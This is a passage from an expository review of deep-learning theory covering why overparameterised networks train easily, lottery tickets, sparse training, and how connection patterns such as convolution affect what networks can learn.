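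Ren, Dandi and colleagues give three conditions under which training one layer after another should work. First, the target has to correlate with its lower-level parts, so that the early layers can learn something before the later ones do. Second, the early layers must be able to fit those parts without also fitting parts of the higher levels. Third, fitting the target's values has to produce features that later layers can reuse. The deep quadratic function meets all three conditions because its products are uncorrelated and each layer can form only products of two of its inputs. The conditions are informal, and the paper presents them as sufficient but not necessary.

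Most of these proofs train the network layer by layer, which greatly simplifies the mathematics. Each layer learns from fixed features, and fitting it is often a problem with a single minimum. In ordinary end-to-end training, all the layers change at once, and the gradient reaches the early layers through later ones that are still random. The proof for random hierarchy models leaves out the later layers while training an earlier one because they would obscure the signal from the label.

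When a network is trained layer by layer, an early layer may fit part of the target that belongs to a higher level. The mistake is never corrected, and the error can grow from layer to layer. Allen-Zhu and Li found a hierarchical target on which layerwise training fails for this reason, and their method relies on later layers to correct the earlier ones. For ordinary training, the evidence that depth helps in this way is mainly experimental, and includes the five-layer network that learned the staircase and the simulations by Dandi and colleagues. Ren, Wang and Lee list end-to-end training on more standard architectures as an open problem.

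## Why do networks with spare units train more easily?

A network is overparameterised if it has more units or weights than it needs to represent the target function or fit the training data. The extra units often make training much easier, even though the target function does not require them and they enlarge the family of functions that training has to search.

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, tested whether spare units make training easier. They generated labels with a network that had 150 inputs, one hidden layer of 60 ReLU units and random weights. They then used SGD to train new networks with 60, 120, 240 or 480 hidden units on those labels. All four sizes could represent the target exactly, but the larger networks converged much faster. The experiment measured speed, so it does not show that the 60-unit network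 would have failed with more time.

In a similar setting, networks without spare units do fail. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained a sum of ReLU units to match a target that was also a sum of ReLU units. The target's weight vectors were perpendicular to each other and had length 1. They used the exact gradient for Gaussian inputs, as if the data were unlimited, and ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each combination of target and network sizes. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a local minimum with a loss clearly above zero.

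| Units in the target | No spare units | One spare unit | Two spare units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

The failures with one spare unit become more common as the target grows, reaching 49.1% for a target of 19 units. Larger targets may therefore need more than two spare units, but Safran and Shamir did not train networks with more than 20 units in total. Using exact arithmetic, they also proved that a true local minimum lies within two millionths of each end point they counted, so these runs had not just slowed down on a flat stretch.

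The smallest example has six units. Five of them each match one of the target's directions almost perfectly, with a weight of 0.99, but also have a weight of 0.31 on the sixth direction. The remaining unit points away from the sixth direction, with a weight of −0.60. To solve the task, it would have to reverse direction while the other five lost their weight on the sixth, but every small change to the weights increases the loss. A seventh unit could presumably match the sixth direction, which would let the other five lose their weight on it gradually.

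Fitting the data is easy if a network has at least as many hidden units as there are training examples. Livni and colleagues point out that one can then leave the hidden weights at their random values and train only the output weights. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 hidden units, this means solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which generally have a solution whatever the labels are. But a network that can fit any labels this way will overfit, meaning it fits the training examples but does not predict new ones well.

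Spare units also cannot remove the cryptographic limits on learning. These limits apply even when a small network with one hidden layer can represent the target and the learner is allowed to return a much larger network.

### Width as a parallel search

*On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) shows that random starting weights are more likely to land in a favourable region as a network grows beyond the size it needs. One example of a favourable start for a single unit comes from learning the parity of a few of many input bits.

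Edelman and colleagues analysed networks that learn the parity of $k$ of the $n$ input bits. Each hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on $s$ randomly chosen bits and 0 on the others. If a unit's $s$ bits include all $k$ relevant ones, its gradient differs between the relevant bits and the rest, and detecting this difference takes about $s^{k-1}$ examples instead of $n^{k-1}$. If the unit misses two or more relevant bits, the target contributes nothing to its expected gradient.

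Suppose four of 100 bits matter. A unit that starts with 51 bits has about a 1 in 16 chance of including all four, and then needs on the order of 130,000 examples. A unit that starts with 11 bits has only a 1 in 12,000 chance, but then needs about 1,300 examples. A network with tens of thousands of these smaller units will probably contain a few that include all four bits. Gradient descent trains all the units at once, so nobody has to know in advance which ones they are. The guarantee for the whole network requires more examples than these figures, by a factor that includes $n^2$.

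The search has a price. Edelman and colleagues prove a version of the statistical query bound for parity that also includes the number of parameters $r$ and the probability of success $\delta$. Suppose training takes $T$ steps with an error of up to $\tau$ in each entry of the gradient, which requires about $1/\tau^2$ examples. If

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta}\le\frac12\binom nk,$$

then for some parity and worst-case gradient errors of this size, training learns nothing about the target with probability at least $1-\delta$. For five bits among 50, the right-hand side is about a million. More units can therefore make up for fewer examples, fewer steps or less luck, but the computation they require is part of the cost.

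Edelman and colleagues also trained about 200,000 networks to compute the parity of three or four bits out of 50 to 300, using widths from 10 to 100,000 units and between 100 and a million examples. Apart from chance variation, widening the network never reduced the success rate, and for some dataset sizes it raised the rate from 0 to 100%. Wider networks also needed fewer training steps. This held for ordinary starting weights as well as sparse ones, although the theorems cover only the sparse case. Adding examples sometimes made success less likely, and Edelman and colleagues do not explain why.

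In a further experiment, they trained a network with 100 hidden units on the parity of five of its 50 input bits and kept only the five units with the largest final weights. They reset these five to their starting weights and trained them alone. The small network learned quickly, whereas most networks of five randomly initialised units did not. Five units were therefore enough, and the other 95 had mainly raised the chance that the network would include five with good starting weights.

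### The infinite-width limit

A very wide network can also train easily without finding any useful units. Each unit contributes so little to the output that tiny changes to all the weights can add up to the change that the data require. If the weights $w$ stay close enough to their starting values $w_0$, the output is approximately

$$p_w(x)\approx p_{w_0}(x)+(w-w_0)\cdot\nabla p_{w_0}(x).$$

The entries of $\nabla p_{w_0}(x)$ are fixed functions of the input, determined by the random starting weights. Training only adjusts their coefficients, as in linear regression. With the squared loss, this problem has no bad local minima, so gradient descent reliably fits the data. Researchers call this lazy training. The predictions depend only on how similar pairs of inputs are, as measured by the neural tangent kernel $\nabla p_{w_0}(x)\cdot\nabla p_{w_0}(x')$, which hardly changes during training.

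The weakness is that the network does not learn features, meaning functions of the input that suit the task. Edelman and colleagues note that a fixed kernel needs at least on the order of $n^k$ examples to learn the parity of $k$ bits among $n$ to a low squared error. For five bits among 50, that is about 300 million examples, ignoring constants, although two dozen are usually enough to identify the five bits. Adding units or training for longer does not help. Width therefore helps with parity only if the weights of some units move far from their initial values.

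Even a tiny network can learn features efficiently. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, consider a target that is the square of a single weighted sum of $d$ Gaussian inputs. They predict that one trained hidden unit, starting from random weights, can find the right direction from about $6d$ examples. Their simulations support this prediction, which rests partly on a heuristic argument about late training. With 1,000 inputs, the unit would need about 6,000 examples, whereas a weighted sum of fixed features needs on the order of $d^2$, or a million, to fit a quadratic target. Gradient descent on this network is still far from optimal, since a better algorithm needs only about $d/2$ examples.

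Whether training is lazy depends on the scale of the starting weights and outputs as well as on width. The infinite-width limit explains why a very large network can fit its data reliably, but it is a poor model of networks whose success depends on learning features.

### Lottery tickets

After training, most of a network's weights are often unnecessary. Pruning can remove more than 90% of the weights without reducing accuracy. Training the large network first can still be worthwhile, because a small network with only the connections left after pruning usually does worse when trained from new random weights.

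Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the original starting weights make a large difference to how well a pruned network trains. They trained a network, removed a share of the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained again, repeating this over many rounds. They call the sparse network a winning ticket if it matches the original network's accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer.

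Their simplest example is a fully connected network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the best point to stop training came 38% earlier than in the full network. With 13.5% left, accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. Performance fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights (fewer than 10,000) remained.

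Frankle and Carbin then kept the surviving connections but gave them new random starting weights. With 21% of the weights left, the reinitialised network took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket to reach its best validation loss, and it was half a percentage point less accurate. The surviving connections alone therefore did not explain the ticket's success. The ticket's weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so the ticket had not started out almost trained.

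Small convolutional networks gave similar results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The pruned networks stayed more accurate than the originals until only about 2% of the weights were left, and the best tickets gained more than three percentage points in accuracy. Two of the three networks also kept or slightly improved their accuracy when they were moderately pruned and then given new random weights, so the connection pattern alone may have helped.

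Initial weights matter less while a pruned network is still large. Liu and colleagues found that VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, could lose up to 80% of them and still match its original accuracy when retrained from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that with further pruning the reinitialised networks fell well behind, while winning tickets still worked with 98.5% of the weights removed. VGG-19 still has about four million weights after losing 80%, so it may have enough spare ones to train from almost any starting weights.

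Frankle and Carbin conjecture that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork within a large network. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. Frankle and Carbin's experiments show that good subnetworks exist, but do not test whether ordinary training relies on them. The parity experiments support the conjecture more directly, but only for a small artificial task.

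The method was also harder to apply to deeper networks. On VGG-19 and a residual network, Frankle and Carbin found tickets only when they used a low learning rate or raised the rate gradually at the start of training. According to *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), deeper networks generally require resetting the weights to their values from shortly after training begins, rather than to their initial values. Finding a ticket may take 15 or more full training runs, so the method shows that a small trainable network exists but doesn't reduce the computation needed for training.

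### Training sparse networks from scratch

Later work examined how a ticket differs from a random sparse network. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the test on networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. Drawing new starting weights and shuffling which connections survived each reduced accuracy, so both the starting weights and the choice of connections contributed.

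A ticket's connections also have to match the starting weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, so a unit that detects edges in one run may have its counterpart in a different position in another. The ticket's connections may therefore fit the wrong units when the starting weights are new. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) reordered the connections to match the new network, and accuracy rose significantly on several image tasks. This suggests that a good connection pattern can work with other starting weights, but their method needs information from trained networks to align it.

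The signs of the starting weights may matter more than their sizes. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sparse network trains well from scratch if its starting weights have the correct signs. Methods that choose the connections before training cannot find these signs. Gadhikar and colleagues rewrote the weights in a form that makes sign changes easier. This improved the results, but the sparse networks still did worse than networks that start dense.

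*AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) examines when weights settle on their final signs under a method that alternates between training all the weights and training only the largest ones. In an image network that kept 10% of its weights, most of the surviving weights had their final sign by the end of an initial period of full training. Later sign changes happened mainly while the removed weights were temporarily restored. Many of these restored weights were near zero but had large gradients, so they could grow quickly and replace others.

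In those later phases, restoring a few weights at a time may be enough. Nittala and colleagues kept the initial period of full training but afterwards brought back only a small share of the removed weights, those with the largest gradients. This matched the original method's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with much less computation. Spare weights thus seem to help by letting the connections and signs change during training.

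Some of a ticket's advantage is visible before sparse training starts. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) examines a small model in which researchers can read the pattern of weights that encodes each feature. Of the places where the trained dense network had stored such a pattern, 66.6% were already at most one error away from a valid pattern in the ticket's starting weights, compared with 45.6% in a random sparse network with the same number of connections. Resetting the ticket to an early point in training, rather than to its starting weights, raised the figure to 76.7%.

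According to *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, finding tickets with the best known accuracy near the start of training, using little compute, was still an open problem in late 2025. For fine-tuning, however, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a large enough random subset of a language model's parameters is sufficient in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Because these models were already pretrained, the result does not mean that a random sparse network can learn language from scratch.

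### Random labels and random guessing

Spare capacity makes it easier to fit the training data, but does not explain why the network predicts new examples well. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with random ones, and a standard convolutional network still fitted them all. Its accuracy on new images was about 10%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, but classified about 86% of new ones correctly.

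"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ different examples with $d$ inputs. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, far fewer than image networks commonly have. The networks trained on true and random labels had the same number of units and weights, so size cannot account for the difference in test accuracy. With true labels, something else must favour solutions that work on new images over the many others that fit the training images equally well.

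This inductive bias may come from gradient descent or from the architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) separated the two by drawing random weights until a draw fit the data, instead of training the network. They used matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them, has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from incomplete measurements. In their experiments the unknown matrix had rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

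Guessing got worse as the network became wider. In the limit, the entries of the product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements doesn't make a guess more accurate on the rest of the matrix. Guessing improved with depth. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so a deep network's guesses already resemble the target, and one that fits the measurements is probably right elsewhere too. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested, at least with linear and tanh units. In this model, then, a wide network needs gradient descent to choose well among the solutions that fit, but depth favors good solutions even without it.

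The theorem on width excludes ReLU, and the one on depth assumes linear units and a rank-one target, which is the kind of target that products of many matrices are biased toward. Experiments on more ordinary networks have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that guessing weights predicted new examples about as well as gradient descent, but Peleg and Hein found that guessing did worse, especially in wide networks.

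### When extra synapses add noise

Spare units may also stop helping if the weights are unreliable, as they are in a brain, where synapse strengths drift even when the animal is not learning. Raman, Rotondo and O'Leary (2019) modelled this in *Fundamental Bounds on Learning Performance in Neural Circuits*. In their model, adding redundant neurons and synapses at first makes learning faster and more accurate. But each synapse also adds noise, and above some optimal size the added noise outweighs the benefit.

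As a toy example, suppose redundancy reduces the error to $100/N$ for $N$ synapses, while noise adds $0.01N$. The total error is 2.5 with 50 synapses, 2 with 100, and 2.5 with 200. If the synapses were less noisy, the best number would be higher, and with no noise there would be no upper limit. The model of Raman and colleagues is more general and does not depend on a particular learning rule. They suggest that it could help explain why some learning disorders involve unusually dense connections, though this remains a hypothesis. Computers store weights with far less noise, so the limit probably matters much less for artificial networks.

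## What does the connection pattern change when size is fixed?

Circuits built from two-input NAND gates can compute any Boolean function. Having few connections per unit therefore does not limit what a network can represent, as long as it has enough units. *Connectivity Versus Entropy* (Abu-Mostafa, 1988) proves that having few connections does limit what the network can learn if each unit learns only from the bits it receives directly.

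The model is a network of $N$ units that learns about an environment, a set of $h$ patterns of $N$ bits each. The patterns appear one at a time, with one bit on each unit. The environment's entropy is $\log_2h$, the number of bits needed to specify one of its patterns. Each unit has access to $K$ bits (its own and those of the units it connects to), so the most it can learn is how often each of the $2^K$ combinations of these bits occurs.

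Take two random environments of the same size, and let $\nu_1(a)$ and $\nu_2(a)$ be the frequencies with which the unit sees combination $a$ in each. The distance

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_a|\nu_1(a)-\nu_2(a)|$$

is 0 if the unit cannot tell the environments apart and 1 if they have no combination in common. Abu-Mostafa proved that in large networks the average distance approaches 1 if $K$ is above the entropy by a fixed fraction of $N$, and 0 if it is below by a fixed fraction. With 100 units and an entropy of 40 bits, the average is at most 0.0014 for a unit that sees 20 bits and at least 0.99999 for one that sees 60.

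If an environment has $2^{40}$ patterns and a unit receives 20 bits of input, each of the $2^{20}$ possible combinations occurs in about a million patterns, whatever the environment. The unit ends up computing the same function in every environment, so a network of such units learns nothing. If the unit receives 60 bits, at most $2^{40}$ of the $2^{60}$ possible combinations can occur, and the environment determines which ones do.

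This limit does not apply to backpropagation because it is not a local rule. The error at the output depends on the whole pattern, and the backward pass carries it to every unit, including units that receive only two bits of input. Abu-Mostafa acknowledges that the assumption excludes sophisticated learning methods, but considers local learning more biologically plausible.

The theorem also assumes random environments, in which neighbouring bits are no more closely related than distant ones. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a unit with only a few connections can capture much of the local structure if they go to neighbouring pixels. Convolutional networks are designed with this connection pattern.

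### Locality and weight sharing

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, illustrate convolution with an image of two rows and three columns. A filter of 2 by 2 weights fits into the image in two positions. If $x_1,\dots,x_6$ are the pixels, numbered row by row, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the weights, the two outputs are

$$y_1=ax_1+bx_2+cx_4+dx_5,\qquad y_2=ax_2+bx_3+cx_5+dx_6.$$

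A fully connected layer of the same size would have 12 independent weights. The convolutional layer is local, meaning each output connects to only one patch of four pixels, so it has eight connections. With weight sharing, both outputs use the same four weights, so the layer responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears.

A fully connected network can represent everything a convolutional one can, by setting some weights to zero and making others equal. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, tested how much each restriction helps in training. One network had eight convolutional layers and the other had one, each followed by two fully connected layers. Neyshabur first removed the weight sharing and then connected every unit to all units in the layer before, without changing the number of units. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through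 the training images:

| Connections | Weights, deep network | Accuracy | Weights, shallow network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local and shared | 1.45 million | 89.79% | 138 million | 87.05% |
| Local, not shared | 3.42 million | 86.07% | 147 million | 85.86% |
| Full | 256 million | 63.62% | 256 million | 78.63% |

Local connections matter far more than weight sharing. In the deep network, local connections improve performance by 22 percentage points, even though they keep only about one weight in 75, and sharing adds less than four points. The benefit of depth also depends on how the units are connected. The deep network is better than the shallow one with shared weights, about equal with local unshared weights, and 15 points worse with full connections.

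Neyshabur also trained a fully connected network with the same depth and number of weights as the shallow one, but with hidden layers of equal width. The shallow network has many more units in its first hidden layer. The equal-width network reached 75.12%, so distributing the units differently changed the result by 3.5 points, about half as much as local connections did.

### Shuffling the pixels

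Gradient descent could in principle find the local solution in a fully connected network, but a symmetry argument explains why it is not biased toward that solution. Suppose we apply the same random reordering of pixels to every training and test image. The images now look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network with standard random initial weights does equally well on them.

Let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, $x$ an image and $P$ the matrix that reorders the pixels. If we reorder the columns of $W$ in the same way, each weight stays with its pixel, and

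$$(WP^{\top})(Px)=Wx.$$

Every unit in the first layer computes the same sum as before, so the rest of the network produces the same output and the same error.

Training preserves this match. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the error signal at its unit times the value of its pixel. If $\delta$ lists the error signals, the gradient is $\delta x^{\top}$ for the original image and $\delta x^{\top}P^{\top}$ for the shuffled one, which is the same matrix with its columns reordered. After every training step, the two networks therefore still differ only in the order of their first-layer weight columns, and the second network's output for each shuffled test image equals the first network's output for the original.

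The two networks started from different weights, $W$ and $WP^{\top}$, but both starts are equally likely if the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution. Averaged over random starts, shuffling therefore makes no difference, whatever the network's depth or width.

When the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, a fully connected network can still learn from the data which pixels tend to vary together, because the shuffling preserves these correlations. It needs examples to learn this because it starts with no bias toward neighbouring pixels. A convolutional network has this bias built in, and it performs much worse when the pixels are shuffled.

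*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that a fully connected network trained by SGD from Gaussian initial weights does equally well after any rotation of the input space, not just after shuffling. Such a rotation can mix the values of all the pixels. With Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, the symmetry covers shuffling and changes of sign but not rotations in general.

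### How many examples the symmetry costs

A learner that does equally well on every rotated version of a task can learn one version only if it can learn them all. Li and colleagues begin with an example in which each input has $d$ entries, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1 and is also the label. Because rotations make no difference to such a learner, its prediction for a new input can depend only on that input's inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than $d/2$ examples, at least half of new inputs have their nonzero entry in a position that no example covered. Their inner products with the training inputs are all zero, so the learner's predictions for them are no better than chance, and it is wrong at least a quarter of the time overall. A unit that applies one shared weight to every position and adds up the results needs only one example.

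The main theorem in "Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?" concerns a task with $2d$ Gaussian inputs, where the label indicates whether the first $d$ or the last $d$ have the larger sum of squares. To reach a fixed accuracy, a fully connected network needs on the order of $d^2$ examples if its training method treats all rotations of the inputs alike. A suitable convolutional network can square the inputs and add up each half, so it only has to learn the weights on those two sums, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on $d$.

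The $d^2$ comes from the number of rotated targets. If $u$ and $v$ are the two halves of the input, these targets include the sign of $u^{\top}Uv$ for every $d\times d$ rotation matrix $U$. Such a matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, or about 500,000 for $d=1{,}000$. Learning the target requires determining most of these parameters to some precision, and each label supplies at most one bit of information.

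In a version with real-valued labels, each target is a weighted sum of the squares of $d$ inputs, with unknown weights. Suppose the goal is to reduce the squared error to a tenth of the error from always predicting zero. When $d=100$, a fully connected network needs at least 4,634 examples for some target, while a convolutional network needs at most 100.

Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for Adam. The network has to tell whether the two white pixels in a row of $d$ pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reduce its error to a quarter, because pixels that are black in all the training images are interchangeable to it, and swapping them can turn an adjacent pair into a separated one. For a row of 10,000 pixels, that is at least 1,000 examples, whereas a convolutional network that fits 12 examples makes no errors with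 99.9% probability.

Li and colleagues also trained networks to tell which of two colour channels was stronger in an image. Small convolutional networks consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer, on both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs. All of these tasks suit convolution unusually well, so the theorems show that the connection pattern can greatly reduce the amount of training data needed, but not how much it does so in ordinary image recognition.

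### How much computation it costs

Symmetry also limits what a network can learn from unlimited data in a reasonable time. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, measure this with a quantity they call alignment. For a target $f$ and a random transformation $g$ of the inputs that training treats as equivalent, it is

$$\max_h\ \mathbb E_g\Big[\big(\mathbb E_x[f(g(x))\,h(x)]\big)^2\Big],$$

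where $h$ ranges over all functions with an average square of 1. If the alignment is tiny, the parity argument carries over to the transformed targets, and the gradient hardly depends on which one supplied the labels.

When the $n$ inputs are +1 or −1 and the initial weights are drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, the transformations shuffle the inputs and flip their signs. The alignment of a parity of $k$ bits is then one divided by the number of ways to choose $k$ bits from $n$. With $n=100$, that is 1/4,950 for two bits or 98 bits, but about $10^{-29}$ for 50 bits. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that noisy gradient descent on some fully connected network of this kind can efficiently find a weak approximation of a target if and only if the target correlates noticeably with a parity of a few bits or of all but a few. If a network of any depth can find such an approximation, one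 with a single hidden layer can too.

They also extended the lower bound for targets with large leaps to fully connected networks of any depth. If the target depends on a fixed number of the $n$ bits and has leap $L$, noisy gradient descent with a fixed step size and noise level needs at least on the order of $n^L$ steps.

For ordinary SGD, they give an example that is trivial to program: the sum of all $n$ inputs, modulo 8. A network with this symmetry learns equally well if an unknown set $S$ of inputs has its signs flipped. The target then becomes

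$$\sum_i x_i-2|S|+4m_S\pmod 8,$$

where $m_S$ is the number of inputs in $S$ that were −1 before the flip. The first term is visible in the input and the second is constant. The last is 0 if $m_S$ is even and 4 if it is odd, so learning the target means learning the parity of an unknown set of bits. If the labels contain random noise, Gaussian elimination no longer works, and cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists. On that assumption, a fully connected network with symmetric random weights cannot learn the sum modulo 8 accurately in polynomial time. A unit with one weight shared by all its inputs would compute the sum directly and leave only a function of one number to learn.

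The results for gradient descent assume that the gradients are noisy and that the transformations leave the input distribution unchanged. Photographs do not meet the second assumption. Symmetry also cannot explain every failure. Shuffling the bits does not change the parity of all $n$ bits, yet Shoshani and Shamir proved that networks with Gaussian initial weights fail to learn it too.

### Can more data replace the wiring?

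Bachmann and colleagues tested how far extra data can compensate for full connections by pretraining fully connected networks on 12 million labelled photographs and then fine-tuning them on smaller collections. The table's first three rows show one network with six blocks of layers, and the fourth shows a network with twelve. Augmentation means training on randomly flipped, cropped and blended copies of the images.

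| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, augmentation | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Pretraining, no augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| Pretraining and augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| Same, twelve blocks, answers averaged over 100 crops | 95.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional), no pretraining | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

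With pretraining and augmentation, the six-block network nearly matched the convolutional one on CIFAR-10 and slightly outperformed it on CIFAR-100, but it remained 31 points behind on ImageNet. Part of that gap may come from image size, because the fully connected networks took images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, while ResNet-18 took them at full resolution. However, ResNet-18 was not trained on the 12 million extra images.

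Pretraining without augmentation was worse than augmentation without pretraining. Cropping or flipping an image requires knowing how its pixels are arranged, so augmentation supplies some of the spatial information that the wiring lacks. The first-layer weights also became more localised with augmentation.

The same need for data affects how best to use additional computation. Bachmann and colleagues found that, for fully connected networks, the best number of parameters grew as the 0.35th power of computation and the best number of training examples as the 0.65th power. With a hundred times as much computation, such a network should have about five times as many parameters and train on about 20 times as many examples. For a transformer, the number of parameters and the number of examples should each grow about tenfold.

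Training can also remove connections. Neyshabur's method, β-LASSO, penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets a weight to zero when it falls below a threshold. This raised the accuracy of the shallow fully connected network on CIFAR-10 from 78.63% to 85.19%, almost as high as with local connections from the start. Most of a first-layer unit's surviving weights connected it to one small area of the image, and the layer had fewer weights left than the locally connected version.

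β-LASSO performs equally well when the pixels are shuffled, so it must have learned from the data which pixels are neighbours. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' theorems, because the $d^2$ bound applies to methods with rotation symmetry, and a penalty on absolute weights breaks that symmetry but keeps the shuffling symmetry. Only the final network has fewer weights, since training still starts with 256 million.

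Neyshabur did not try to learn weight sharing. According to Bachmann and colleagues, d'Ascoli and colleagues temporarily imposed both local connections and weight sharing by training a convolutional network for a while and then continuing to train it as a fully connected one. The resulting network performed well if the convolutional phase lasted long enough. Wiring can therefore help by guiding early training, even if the restrictions are later removed.

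### Random and searched wiring

Connections between larger parts of a network seem to need less careful design. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) built image networks from random graphs with 32 nodes per stage. Each node adds up its inputs, applies a ReLU, and then applies a convolution. The links between nodes have almost no parameters, so rewiring them changes the amount of arithmetic by only about 2%.

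The networks in the main comparison used about 580 million operations per image. The best wiring rule reached 73.8% accuracy on ImageNet. It places the nodes in a ring, links each to its four nearest neighbours and then moves most of the links at random. Another rule, which attaches each new node to a single earlier one, reached 70.7%. Networks from the same rule typically differed by only a few tenths of a point. The second rule produces far fewer links, so the three-point gap is not due to arrangement alone. But within the ring design, networks with some links moved at random always did better than regular rings with the same number of links.

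With more computation, the random networks averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network that uses about as many operations. The random networks had 31.9 million parameters and ResNet-50 had 25.6 million, which may explain some of the advantage. ResNeXt-50, a hand-designed network with 25.0 million parameters, reached 78.4%. Since every node is a convolution, the random networks keep the local connections and shared weights that made the largest difference in Neyshabur's experiments.

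In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) searched for wiring that works without trained weights. Their search starts from networks with no hidden units. It inserts units, adds connections and changes the units' nonlinear functions at random, and keeps the networks that do best. Every connection in a network has the same weight, and the search tests each network with six values of that weight between −2 and 2. It also favours networks with few connections.

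In one task, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. When all connections had the same random weight, the best network found by the search scored 515 on average and a hand-designed network scored 7. With the best shared weight, they scored 723 and 8. After each weight was trained individually, they scored 932 and 918, so the wiring found by the search hardly improved the final result. On handwritten digits, the search found a network that classified about 92% correctly without weight training.

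The search is a form of learning, and its results are stored in the connections and the choice of nonlinear functions. These networks also fail if each connection gets its own random weight, mainly because the weights no longer all have the same sign. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a pruning method that finds good subnetworks among individually random weights, but these subnetworks work only with those particular weights.

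### Learned connections between logic gates

Networks of two-input gates, which can represent any Boolean function, also allow a direct comparison between adding units and improving their connections. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to classify images. During training, each unit is a weighted mixture of smooth versions of the 16 possible logic functions of two bits, such as $xy$ for AND, so that gradient descent can adjust it. Each unit ends up as one of these 16 functions.

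In an earlier method, DiffLogicNet, each unit receives two randomly chosen inputs and learns only which function to apply to them. Wang and colleagues instead give each unit 16 candidates, each with its own function and its own pair of inputs. If one candidate has at least 95% of the weight once a unit's weights have settled, they keep it and replace the other 15 with new random candidates. If none has more than 40%, they replace all 16. In both methods, a unit has 16 trainable weights and ends training with two inputs.

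| Units | Random connections, CIFAR-10 | Learned connections, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 52.84% | 56.13% |
| 512,000 | 59.90% | 62.84% |
| 1.28 million | 62.57% | 64.53% |

With learned connections, 512,000 units slightly outperformed 1.28 million randomly connected ones. Learning the connections therefore helped about as much as using 2.5 times as many units. Accuracy in the smallest network also rose steadily as more of its layers learned their connections, so the benefit extended beyond the layer that receives the image.

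Local connections and weight sharing further reduced the number of units needed. A convolutional version with learned connections reached 65.56% accuracy with 291,000 units, a higher accuracy than the network without convolution achieved with 1.28 million. All these accuracies are still far below those of ordinary convolutional networks, whose units can have many inputs and adjustable weights.

### Every wiring of four units

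Very small networks have few enough connection patterns that researchers can test them all. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, did this for recurrent networks, in which connections can form loops. Four units have 12 possible connections, excluding those from a unit to itself, which gives 4,096 wirings. Talpir and Schneidman trained each wiring on all 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits.

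The input bits set the initial states of the four units. The units then update their states three times, and an output unit reads their final states. A wiring succeeds on a function if at least one of ten training runs gets all 16 inputs right. Because training covers every input, the experiment tests whether gradient descent can fit a function, not whether the network generalises.

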